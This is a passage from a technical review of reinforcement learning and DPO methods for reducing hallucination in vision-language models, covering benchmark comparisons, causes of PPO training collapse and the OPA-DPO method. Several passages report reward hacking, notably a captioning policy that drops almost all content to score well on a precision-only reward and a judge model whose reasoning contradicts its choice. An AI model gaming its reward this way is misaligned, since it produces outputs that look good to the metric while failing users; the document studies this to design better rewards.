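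PPO's lead on POPE is less impressive than it looks, partly because PPO and DPO used different prompts. PPO used POVID's, which come from LLaVA's instruction data, and DPO used VLFeedback's, which come from nine datasets. In another Apple experiment, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 preferred answers from VLFeedback, had GPT-4 corrupt them to make the rejected ones, and ran DPO. When they limited the prompts to those from LLaVA's instruction data, POPE rose from 85.59 to 87.63 and MMHal-Bench-V fell from 3.33 to 2.96. If prompts affect PPO in the same way, they explain about two points of its lead on POPE, but they also lowered its MMHal-Bench-V score.

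The other reason is the amount of DPO training. DPO on 5,000 VLFeedback pairs left the POPE score unchanged at 86.31, and the large drop came only with the full dataset. PPO scores 1.2 points higher than the smaller DPO run, and the prompts alone could explain that gap.

DPO probably scores higher on LLaVA-Bench mainly because it imitates GPT-4V's answers, not because it learns better from comparisons. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answers, many of which GPT-4V wrote, and GPT-4 judges the benchmark. PPO uses those answers only to train the reward model, so its policy can't imitate them.

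The tuning was also unequal. For DPO, Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of passes and β, and reported the best result. For PPO, they compared values of β but listed only one learning rate and one batch size.

On VLFeedback's labels, PPO was about as good as DPO at reducing hallucination or somewhat better, so these results don't show that PPO is worse at it. They show that DPO can use labels that PPO can't. The likely reason is that DPO never uses its implicit reward to score new text. If DPO learns from POVID that GPT-4V's kind of embellishment is bad, the model becomes less likely to embellish that way, which does no harm, and it still learns from the pairs not to mention a bowl that isn't in the picture. PPO has to use what it learns from the same pairs to rank thousands of answers unlike any in the dataset. This is a good practical reason to choose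 DPO for a narrow dataset of corrected or corrupted answers.

### Why online DPO won on one dataset and lost on the other

Amirloo and colleagues compared offline, online and mixed DPO on POVID and on RLHF-V.

| Training | Dataset | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48% |
| Online DPO | POVID | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45% |
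| Mixed DPO | POVID | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53% |
| Offline DPO | RLHF-V | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26% |
| Online DPO | RLHF-V | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13% |
| Mixed DPO | RLHF-V | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.82% |

With POVID, offline DPO did better on both hallucination benchmarks and on coverage, while online DPO did better on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. Mixed DPO kept most of both advantages. With RLHF-V, online DPO tied with offline DPO on MMHal-Bench-V and beat it on every other measure in the table. The paper describes this as a consistent win on all benchmarks, though offline DPO was slightly ahead on the original MMHal-Bench, 3.15 to 3.10.

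Offline DPO uses the dataset's prompts, answers and preferences, while online DPO uses only its images and prompts, because the policy writes the answers and the 34B model judges them. How well the dataset's answers suit the model therefore affects the offline result heavily but the online result hardly at all.

POVID's answers suit LLaVA 1.6 well. The preferred answers come from data the model had already trained on, and the rejected ones are nearly identical except for the inserted errors, so each pair gives a clear signal about hallucination. Pairs sampled from the policy give a weaker signal because the two answers may contain the same error or differ mainly in wording. The judge's choice then provides little information about what is in the image.

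RLHF-V's answers suit LLaVA 1.6 less well. They are human-corrected descriptions from several other models, such as Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, whose style probably differs from LLaVA 1.6's. Offline DPO on these pairs lowered LLaVA-Bench by ten points and coverage by four, perhaps because the model learned more from the pairs than just the corrections. Online DPO on the same prompts reached the same hallucination score and left coverage unchanged at 68.13%. Most of its other advantages over offline DPO were smaller losses, since it still scored below the original model on POPE, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. But its half-point improvement on MMHal-Bench-V without any loss of coverage is one of the best results in the study.

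The two online rows use the same algorithm, starting model and judge, so they also show how much the prompts matter. RLHF-V's prompts led to a score of 3.27 on MMHal-Bench-V, and POVID's led to 2.94. That difference is as large as the improvement from most of the training methods in the paper. POPE scores moved in the opposite direction, as they did when Amirloo and colleagues changed the prompts in their corruption experiment.

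The results also depended on the judge. When LLaVA 1.6-7B judged its own answers to POVID's prompts, the MMHal-Bench-V score after training was 2.72, no better than before, compared with 2.94 with the 34B judge. Fresh answers therefore did not help by themselves. The 7B model had picked the right answer in 79% to 93% of the datasets' pairs, but pairs of its own answers are presumably harder to judge, because it has to detect errors it has just made.

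The preferred answers don't have to come from a stronger model. In another version of the corruption experiment, Amirloo and colleagues took them either from GPT-4V or from LLaVA 1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training. The MMHal-Bench-V score was 3.02 with GPT-4V and 3.01 with LLaVA 1.5-7B, and the LLaVA-Bench score was slightly higher with the weaker source. The realism of the errors in the rejected answers mattered more. The trained policy got worse when a less capable model inserted the errors or when the rejected answers contained obvious signs of tampering.

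Amirloo and colleagues' own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, generates the rejected answers without GPT-4 or a judge. The model completes the sentences of a correct answer while 99% of the image vectors are hidden. If the result means nearly the same as the original, the program tries again, up to five times in all. The correct answer is used as the preferred one. This procedure produced the earlier example in which a parking meter became a fire hydrant.

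This method also allows a cleaner test of online training, because the program can generate the rejected answers either once before training or repeatedly with the current policy. The prompts and preferred answers stay the same, and no judge's quality can affect the result. On 5,000 POVID prompts, the MMHal-Bench-V score was 2.71 with rejected answers generated before training and 2.99 with those generated by the current policy, while coverage fell from 75.58% to 74.09%. When each pair also included GPT-4V's corrupted answer as a second rejected answer, the scores were 2.72 and 2.81. Both differences favour online training, but only weakly, because the first is only slightly larger than the benchmark's likely standard error and the second is well within it.

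## Why some multimodal PPO runs collapse and others hold

Apple's PPO and RLOO runs both collapsed with the POVID reward model and stayed stable with the VLFeedback one, so the reward probably caused those collapses. PPO can also collapse because of a poor critic, a weak KL penalty or numerical faults in the loss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help separate these causes, although most of the detailed work on critics uses tasks without images. Two multimodal PPO projects that did not collapse provide a comparison.

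### What a collapse looks like

A run collapses when training ruins the policy and further training doesn't repair it. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in a vision-language model they trained to judge other models' answers. The run failed at around step 150, when the loss became "not a number", the output of an undefined calculation, and the model wrote garbled text up to the maximum length.

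In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) saw other patterns on text-only tasks. In some runs the reward dropped suddenly, and in another almost every answer grew until it hit the length limit. The critic's predictions also often swung wildly.

These signs don't identify the cause. Runaway length, for example, can come from a numerical fault, from a reward model that gives long answers higher scores, or from the way the training program handles unfinished answers. Collapse differs from reward hacking, where a run can stay stable and the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

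### A reward model that knows the policy's mistakes

Apple's POVID reward model had learned to distinguish original answers from GPT-4V's edits, which helped little in ranking the policy's own answers. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model much more broadly and used it in a PPO run that did not collapse.

InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward started its reward model from InternLM-XComposer2.5, the 7B vision-language model that PPO would later train. Training updated the language model and a new scoring layer but left the image encoder and connector frozen. The training data combined public comparisons, including VLFeedback, with new pairs. In each new pair, the preferred answer was a good one from the supervised data. InternLM-XComposer2.5 generated several other answers to the same prompt, and one of these became the rejected answer if GPT-4o judged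 it worse or a checking program found it wrong.

The reward model was therefore trained on many of the policy's real mistakes. The policy's answer is always the rejected one in the new pairs, which creates a risk similar to POVID's: a reward model could learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. The public comparisons probably made that shortcut less useful, because their chosen and rejected answers both come from many models.

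PPO used prompts from the same preference data, mostly for open conversation and instruction following. The win rate on WildVision, a test of open conversation, rose from 37.5% to 74.6%. Scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading text in images changed by between −1.7 and +3.1 points, so the policy had not collapsed.

The reward model also remained useful after PPO changed the policy. When Zang and colleagues sampled four answers from the trained policy and used the reward model to choose one, the WildVision score rose further, to 77.7%, while the average answer length grew only from 274 to 283 tokens. If PPO had led the policy to produce answers that the reward model couldn't judge, this selection should have helped little or done harm.

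The run was stable but still susceptible to length bias. Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the PPO policy's answers averaged 361 tokens, and its scores rose on all four conversation and instruction benchmarks. The team kept the filter anyway, because the GPT-based judges on these benchmarks give long answers higher scores even when the extra detail is unnecessary.

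Zang and colleagues did not run a hallucination benchmark on the PPO policy, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about hallucination. On VL-RewardBench, their reward model picked the right answer in 62.5% of the hallucination pairs, compared with 84.7% of the general pairs. A reward model can evidently be good enough to keep PPO stable and still miss many hallucinations.

### Overflowing ratios and extreme advantages

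Zhang and colleagues traced the R1-Reward crash to a different cause, two numerical faults. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with Reinforce++, which keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping but has no critic. The policy read a question and two candidate answers, wrote a comparison and ended with "1" or "2". Most of its reward came from checking that choice against a label, so a failing reward model is an unlikely explanation for the crash.

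PPO programs store probabilities as logarithms. To get the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it, they subtract the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiate the difference. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four tokens that each have a current log-probability of −0.1. The losses below use the usual clipping limit of 0.2.

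| Old log-probability | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.905 | e^9.9 = 19,930 | −1.0 | 19,930 |
| −0.2 | 0.819 | 0.905 | e^0.1 = 1.11 | −1.0 | 1.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.819 | 0.905 | e^0.1 = 1.11 | +0.5 | −0.55 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.905 | e^4.9 = 134 | −0.5 | 67 |

The first token makes up more than 99% of the total loss. Clipping doesn't limit this loss, because PPO leaves the ratio unclipped when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. The gradient that lowers the token's probability therefore grows with how much that probability has risen. With an advantage of +1, the same ratio would produce a loss of only −1.2.

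An even larger difference can make the exponential too large for the computer's number format. In one common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, so the exponential overflows once the difference between the logarithms passes 11.1. Formats with a wider range overflow at larger differences but still allow losses like the one in the first row.

The fix is to clamp the difference to between −6.9 and 6.9 before taking the exponential, which keeps the ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000. In standard training software, a value outside those limits has a gradient of zero, so the first token would stop influencing the update, and PPO would not push it back down on that batch either.

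Ratios far from 1 can arise only if the policy changes between sampling an answer and training on it. The ratio is essentially 1 on the first update after sampling, but it can drift on later updates that use the same set of answers. R1-Reward sampled 256 answers at a time and updated on batches of 128, with no KL penalty to slow the policy's change.

The other fault is in advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose that 255 of 256 judgements are correct and earn 1, while one is wrong and earns 0:

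mean = 255/256 = 0.9961

standard deviation = √(0.9961 × 0.0039) = 0.0624

normalised advantage of the wrong judgement = (0 − 0.9961) / 0.0624 ≈ −15.97

Zhang and colleagues give the normalized advantage of a single wrong judgement in a batch of 256 as −15.96. Each correct judgement gets only about +0.06, so the error has 255 times as much weight. The problem appears late in training, when the model is nearly always right. It also grows with batch size, because one failure among n answers gets an advantage of −√(n − 1). That would be about −32 in a batch of 1,024, but only −2.65 in a group of eight, a common size in GRPO.

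Zhang and colleagues set every normalised advantage beyond ±3 to zero. In the example, this removes the outlier, which is also the only mistake in the batch, so the model learns nothing from that mistake.

The two faults compound because the loss multiplies the ratio by the advantage. A ratio of 19,930 with an advantage of −15.97 gives a loss of about 318,000. This may explain why either limit alone was enough to prevent an outright crash. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 71.9% with both limits, 69.0% with only the ratio limit and 67.4% with only the advantage limit. All three beat the 64.8% that the model scored before reinforcement learning.

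R1-Reward also shows how text can degrade where the reward doesn't check it. Because the reward initially covered only the final choice and the format, the model sometimes argued that answer 2 was better and then chose answer 1. Zhang and colleagues added a second model to check whether the reasoning matched the choice. The resulting reward is

choice correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × correct format

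Among answers in the right format, a correct and consistent one earns a reward of 2, a correct but inconsistent one earns 1.5, and a wrong but consistent one earns 0.5. The consistency bonus is multiplied by correctness, so the model can't earn it with a wrong answer, even a well-argued one.

### When the critic destabilises training

Zhou and colleagues studied PPO on programming problems with graded scores (FrontierCS), competition mathematics (AIME24) and questions that require a search engine (Search-R1). None of the tasks involved images. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B. Every method they compared except their own, EasyPPO, collapsed on at least one task.

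Zhou and colleagues' setup rules out several explanations for the collapses. The rewards came from programs and known answers, so no learned reward model could fail. They updated the policy once per batch of answers, which keeps PPO's probability ratios near 1. For every method, they trained the critic for 30 steps before updating the policy and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The critic is therefore the likely cause, and they identify two ways it fails.

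One factor is how training handles answers that hit the length limit. Their rewards are unreliable, so training programs often discard these answers. Suppose that finished answers to a prompt earn 0.6 on average, unfinished ones earn 0, and the policy finishes 80% of its answers. The true average reward is 0.48. If the program leaves unfinished answers out of both the policy and critic updates, the critic learns to predict 0.6. A policy that finished only 40% of its answers but averaged 0.7 on those would then appear better, although its true average would be only 0.28.

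This happened on the programming problems, where the reward of finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. To fix this, Zhou and colleagues hide unfinished answers from the policy but show them to the critic. In the example, the critic then predicts 0.48, finished answers get an average advantage of +0.12, and PPO makes finishing more likely.

The other failure comes from prompts whose rewards vary by different amounts. For a given prompt, the critic's expected squared error is

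(prediction − average reward)² + variance of the reward

The critic can learn a prompt's average reward but not the random variation around it, and that variation also affects the size of its updates. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. Even if the critic predicts both averages perfectly, its expected squared error is 0.01 on the first and 0.25 on the second. By this measure, the noisier prompt continues to disturb the critic 25 times as strongly.

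EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, which evens out the noise. It also splits each batch of 512 answers into four for the critic's updates. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient above a size limit, so one extreme answer can weaken what the critic learns from the rest of its batch. Splitting limits this effect to 127 other answers instead of 511. Smaller batches are noisier, however, and without the division by the standard deviation, splitting turned a temporary drop in reward into a lasting collapse.

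| Best validation score | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished answers hidden from the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The gains look modest because the table uses each run's best checkpoint, which can come from before a collapse. The setups differ more in reliability. Across three critic initialisations on FrontierCS, none of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with the middle row's setup did. One stable run is therefore weak evidence that a PPO recipe is reliable.

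A low critic loss is not sufficient evidence either. In one of the other methods, the critic predicted rewards almost perfectly only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because rewards for uniformly bad answers are easy to predict.

The argument about reward noise should carry over to images, because it depends only on the rewards. Multimodal training sets often mix yes/no questions with long descriptions, and the rewards for the two probably vary by very different amounts. The problem with unfinished answers matters less for captions of about 100 tokens than for long visual reasoning. *EasyPPO* does not test either remedy in a multimodal setting.

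### How much to rely on the critic

A critic can also steer updates in the wrong direction without causing a collapse. The InternLM run depended heavily on its critic. With λ = 0.95 and a discount of 0.99 per token, the final score's direct contribution to a token's advantage is multiplied by about 0.94 for each token between that token and the end. About 5% remains for a token 50 places before the end. For earlier tokens in a 274-token answer, the advantage comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. Zang and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which probably helped, but they didn't test another starting point.

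Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method's updates with two numbers. Alignment, c, measures how closely the average update points in the direction that would raise the true reward fastest. The noise scale, ν, measures how much individual samples scatter around that average. With B answers per update, the expected agreement with the best direction is approximately

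c / √(1 + ν/B)

A critic usually lowers the noise, but it can also lower the alignment if its predictions are wrong. Suppose PPO has alignment c = 0.8 and noise ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 answers, PPO's agreement is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 4,096 answers, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90. GRPO overtakes PPO at 1,500 answers because a larger batch averages out noise but doesn't correct the critic's bias.

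In the language-model results, PPO led GRPO when each update used fewer answers, but lost that lead as the number grew. On mathematics problems, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, while GRPO tied or beat every PPO variant with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 answers and tied GRPO at 2,048. PPO variants that relied less on the critic's intermediate predictions stayed competitive in larger batches.

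Computation followed the same pattern. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU-hours rather than measuring the total.

The general trade-off should apply to images, but the crossover points may not. In captioning, as in the mathematics task, the model writes one fairly short answer and gets one reward. If the mathematics results carried over, a critic would be useful at Apple's PPO batch size of 32 and make less difference at LLaVA-RLHF's 256. No image experiment in the study tests this.

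Wei and colleagues gave their critic information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. A captioning critic could similarly receive a list of the objects in the image, so it could lower its prediction as soon as the policy mentioned a refrigerator that wasn't in the image.

### The KL penalty and a captioning policy that held

A weak KL penalty alone doesn't explain these collapses. R1-Reward trained stably with a KL coefficient of zero once it had numerical safeguards, and EasyPPO stayed stable at a coefficient where other methods collapsed. A weak penalty does increase the risk of collapse, because it lets the policy move further toward answers that the reward model misjudges and lets probabilities change faster between updates.

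*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled KL penalty in a PPO design that directly targets hallucination. The policy, critic and reference model share one frozen copy of InstructBLIP. The policy adds 20 trainable vectors in front of the prompt, and the critic replaces the model's output layer with a linear layer that predicts a single number. The vectors and the linear layer together amount to about 0.01% of the model's weights.

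The reward needs no preference labels. A program calculates the Object Consistency Score by comparing the objects in a finished caption with those labelled in the image. Like Long and colleagues' Caption Score, it is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision (the share of mentioned objects that are real). The calculation for the invented kitchen with eight labelled objects is as follows.

| Answer | Reward for precision only | Object Consistency Score |
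|---|---|---|
| Short answer, four real objects | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long answer, seven real and two false | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Long answer without the two false objects | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Precision alone scores the short answer above the flawed long one and doesn't increase for the three extra objects in the corrected version. The combined score ranks the corrected long answer first. Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy on COCO with each reward.

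| Reward | Hallucinated share of mentioned objects | Captions with a hallucinated object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% |
| Precision only | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Object Consistency Score | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

The precision-only policy is a clear case of reward hacking, since its captions had low hallucination rates but little content. The policy trained with the combined reward had almost the same rates and kept nearly all the coverage. The "41%" reduction in the paper's abstract is a drop of 41.3 percentage points in the share of captions with a hallucinated object, from 59.1% in the main comparison to 17.8%. The relative reduction is 70%.

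Captions also became shorter, averaging 81 tokens instead of 110. Removing false objects explains some of this. The discount of 0.99 per token may explain more, because at the start of the caption, a reward 81 tokens away counts for about a third more than the same reward 110 tokens away.

Object counts don't measure grammar, so a policy could in principle earn a high reward with a bare list of objects. The KL penalty discourages this by lowering the reward for every token on which the policy departs from InstructBLIP. During training, the penalty's coefficient rises when the KL is above its target of 0.05 and falls when the KL is below it.

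The KL target of 0.05 is presumably an average per token. A target of 0.05 per caption would be too low, because reducing the share of captions with a hallucination from 59.1% to 17.8% requires a KL of at least 0.36 per caption, if the evaluation samples captions as training does. At 0.05 per token, the total over 81 tokens would be about 4.

The two multimodal projects held with very different settings.

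| | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | Captioning study |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | learned from preference pairs | precision and coverage of labelled objects |
| Critic | starts as a copy of the reward model | linear layer on the frozen policy model |
| KL penalty | coefficient not reported | adaptive, target 0.05 |
| Discount per token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hallucination after PPO | not reported | much lower |

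The published formulas for InternLM-XComposer2.5 contain no KL term, although Zang and colleagues say the policy stays close to the reference model. Their clipping formula compares the policy with the reference model instead of the policy that wrote the answers. This may just be loose notation. Taken literally, though, the formula would stop rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% above its probability under the reference model, which is a much tighter limit than ordinary PPO's.

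Nguyen and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed near its target and that they saw no reward collapse. They ran each setting once and selected the best checkpoint, so their evidence for any single setting is limited. But they trained eight models with different rewards, datasets, sources of object labels or base models (including LLaVA), which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the stability. The paper doesn't show whether the frozen model, the KL control or the rule-based reward prevented collapse, because no experiment removes them one at a time.

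The reward also worked despite labeling errors. When an object detector replaced the human labels, the share of captions with a hallucination fell to 22.3% or 25.5%, depending on the detector. The detector takes only the image as input, so the policy's wording cannot change what it detects. The policy can still learn to avoid mentioning objects that the detector tends to miss. A learned reward model reads the policy's text, which gives the policy many more errors to exploit.

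The reward that provides this protection covers only hallucinated objects and ignores colours, positions and actions. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model describes zebras "standing on top of each other", and the object score doesn't measure whether that is true.

### Which causes are specific to images

The numerical faults are common to PPO and related algorithms. They come from calculations on probabilities and rewards that would also overflow in a text-only model. Reward noise and the treatment of unfinished answers are also general problems, although Zhou and colleagues demonstrated them only on text. A weak KL penalty can make any of these problems worse.

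Images mainly add ways for the reward to fail. A multimodal reward model can learn to score the text without using the image, as Apple's probably did, or it can miss the same visual details as the policy because both use the same image encoder. Text-only reward models learn shortcuts too, but they have no separate image input to ignore.

A critic in a vision-language model has the same blind spots, but they do less harm. If λ is 1, a critic that cannot detect the missing refrigerator only leaves more noise in the advantages. With a lower λ, its errors also bias them. A better critic probably would not have been enough to prevent the collapse at Apple, because RLOO collapsed there without using a critic. For those failures, the more promising remedies are a reward model trained on answers like the policy's own, or a rule that checks the answer against labels.

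## OPA-DPO: whether offline pairs must come from the model itself

Reward models work best on answers like those in their training data. DPO has no separate reward model, but the source of its training answers may matter just as much. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO cannot learn a preferred answer that the reference model would almost never write.

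OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO) fine-tunes the model on the preferred answers before DPO begins. On one benchmark, this halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. The claim that offline pairs must come from the model itself can't be strictly true, because RLHF-V's human corrections worked well without this step. It is less clear how much worse offline training works when someone else writes the answers.

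### Three kinds of preference pair

Yang and colleagues sort earlier DPO methods by who wrote the two answers.

| Kind of pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Weakness, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors (POVID) | an existing correct answer | the same answer with added errors | the model may never make these errors |
| Expert corrections (RLHF-V) | the model's answer, corrected by a person or a stronger model | the model's original answer | the correction is off-policy |
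| The model's own answers (RLAIF-V) | the better of two answers by the model | the worse one | both may contain the same error |

In the invented kitchen, the model tends to add a refrigerator that isn't there. Suppose that at this point in the description it gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 and "piano" 0.001. If GPT-4V inserts a piano into the rejected answer, training can lower the probability of "piano" by at most 0.001, so "refrigerator" remains likely. A correction that replaces "refrigerator" with "oven" targets the right error, but the model may rarely write "oven" there. If the model writes both answers and both mention the refrigerator, the pair contains no information about that error.

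The published results only partly fit this account. On AMBER, 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contained a hallucination without further training. In Yang and colleagues' retests, the rate was 34.3% for POVID, 35.6% for HA-DPO, which uses GPT-4's corrections, and 16.2% for RLAIF-V, but these methods also differ in their prompts, judges and amount of training. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Xiao and colleagues' severity-weighted DPO reached 13.4% with 8,000 corrections and no alignment step, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

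### The argument from the KL penalty

Yang and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective that DPO shares with PPO. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability and the policy gives it any positive probability, the KL is infinite and no reward can offset it. They conclude that the policy can only produce answers that the reference model could already produce.

Language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero, however, because the final layer gives every token some positive probability. Very small probabilities are also normal, even for answers the model has just written. An answer of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.4 each has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its probability is above a small threshold, but whether a long answer passes depends heavily on its length.

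Suppose an answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model and training raises it to 0.01. Its contribution to the KL is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁴⁰) = 0.01 × 87.5 ≈ 0.87 nats

(A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) At β = 0.1, this reduces the reward by less than 0.1, which is far from infinite.

The change still gains too little reward to justify the penalty, because the policy gives the answer only 1% of the time. It is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is about 8.7 points above the average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means annotators would choose the answer 99.98% of the time. So the penalty does make it hard to learn one exact, improbable text.

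But to avoid this kind of hallucination, the policy only has to learn to write "oven" instead of "refrigerator" in whatever sentence it is writing, not to reproduce an exact text. If those are the only two options and the probability of "oven" rises from 1% to 50%, the KL is 1.6 nats, which subtracts 0.16 from the reward. The change is a net gain if the reward for "oven" is at least a third of a point higher than for "refrigerator".

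The argument also assumes that DPO enforces the KL penalty, which it does only indirectly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL when the dataset covers only some of the possible answers. Online reinforcement learning can control the KL by measuring it on the policy's own samples.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer, "A cup", and the rejected answer, "A cup and a bowl", a probability of 0.5 each, and a string of gibberish 10⁻⁴⁰. Another policy gives "A cup" 0.01, "A cup and a bowl" 0.000001, and the gibberish nearly all the rest. At β = 0.1, this policy's DPO loss is 0.34, about half the starting value of 0.69, because the loss compares only the two answers in the pair. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 91 nats. DPO can therefore move a model toward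 answers that the reference model would almost never write, though those answers may not be useful. *P²-DPO* (2026) nevertheless repeats the KL argument and calls learning such answers "mathematically impossible".

Although Yang and colleagues say that the problem affects only DPO, since PPO samples its own answers, online training with PPO has a related limit. PPO has no direct way to learn an answer it never samples, because that answer can't earn a reward.

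### The argument from the gradient

A better reason to expect trouble is that a pair's weight in the DPO update shrinks from 0.5 as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. Suppose the preferred answer starts at 10⁻⁴⁰, and training raises its log-probability by 40 nats while the rejected answer stays the same. At β = 0.1:

implicit reward of the preferred answer = 0.1 × 40 = 4

weight = σ(−4) ≈ 0.018

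new probability = e⁴⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

The pair now contributes almost nothing to training, yet the model would still almost never write the preferred answer. If half of the gap had come from lowering the rejected answer's probability, the weight would be the same, but the preferred answer's probability would have reached only about 5 × 10⁻³². By contrast, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.01 can gain at most 4.6 nats before its probability reaches 1, so the weight stays above 0.38 unless the rejected answer's probability falls.

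Improbable text also gains log-probability faster. When training raises a token's score in the final layer, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This rate is 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 for one at 0.9. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single update can push the weight towards zero.

This argument holds for answers that differ from the model's own writing throughout, but it is weaker for small corrections. Suppose a correction changes two words that each have a probability of 0.001, and no other probabilities change during training. Raising both to 0.5 increases the answer's log-probability by 12.4 nats, and the weight is then still 0.22, so the policy can learn both words before the updates fade. This may partly explain why RLHF-V's minimal corrections worked and why full rewrites by a stronger model could work less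 well.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer another argument, based on single tokens, in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They show mathematically that one step of off-policy training doesn't narrow the gap between the model's most probable hallucinated token and a correct one. However, the result excludes the token in the training example, which in a correction is usually the right word, so it mainly concerns correct alternatives that the data doesn't contain.

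### How OPA-DPO works

OPA-DPO aims to keep the precision of expert corrections and make them probable before DPO starts. It has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images, drawn at random from the RLAIF-V dataset. Sampling at temperature 1 brings out the model's own typical errors.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer sentence by sentence. It scores how wrong each sentence is, classifies the error as one of vision or of language, and changes as little as possible to correct it.
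3. Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on the preferred answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, which they treat as ground truth. This takes two passes with LoRA, including corrections to the image encoder's weights.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. It makes four passes over the data at β = 0.1.

Step 3 makes the preferred answers more probable, but the model generated the rejected answers before fine-tuning, so they become somewhat less typical of the model that DPO trains. GPT-4V's corrections can also contain hallucinations, and Yang and colleagues mark some in the one example of its feedback that the paper prints.

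The loss in step 4 has three terms. Let R(y, m) be the implicit reward of answer y for image m, measured against the fine-tuned model. Let y_o be the model's original answer, y_c the corrected one, y_g the one from the RLAIF-V dataset, and m′ a copy of the image with 30% of its pixels masked. Leaving out the weights on individual sentences, the terms are

correction term = −log σ( R(y_g, m) − R(y_o, m) ) − log σ( R(y_c, m) − R(y_o, m) )

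image term = −log σ( R(y_g, m) − R(y_g, m′) ) − log σ( R(y_c, m) − R(y_c, m′) )

anchor term = −log σ( R(y_g, m) ) − log σ( R(y_c, m) )

total = correction term + 0.2 × image term + anchor term

The correction term is ordinary DPO on two pairs. The image term rewards the policy for giving a good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with the damaged one, which discourages it from relying on language patterns instead of the image. Because the two images differ, the normalising factor Z doesn't cancel as it does in ordinary DPO, so DPO's derivation doesn't apply to this term. The anchor term discourages DPO from lowering the probability of the preferred answer. The image and anchor terms come from an earlier method, mDPO.

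The sentence weights are meant to focus the correction term on errors, but the published table lists a weight of 2.5 for error-free sentences and 1.0 for completely wrong ones, which would do the opposite. Either the table or the description is probably wrong. The weights had little effect. Removing both them and the similar weights in the image term raised the 7B model's AMBER rate from 11.6% to 12.6%.

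The image term matters more. Without it, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER answers ended in endless repetition, compared with 0.6% in the full version. Too large an image term also does harm. With a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.2, 20.8% of the AMBER answers repeated themselves, coverage dropped to 43.5%, and the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination rose from 45% to 59%. Tuning on the AMBER rate alone would still have selected this worse model, because that rate fell to 9.3%.

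### Fewer hallucinations, with some loss of detail

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Training | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, hallucinated share of mentions | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object |
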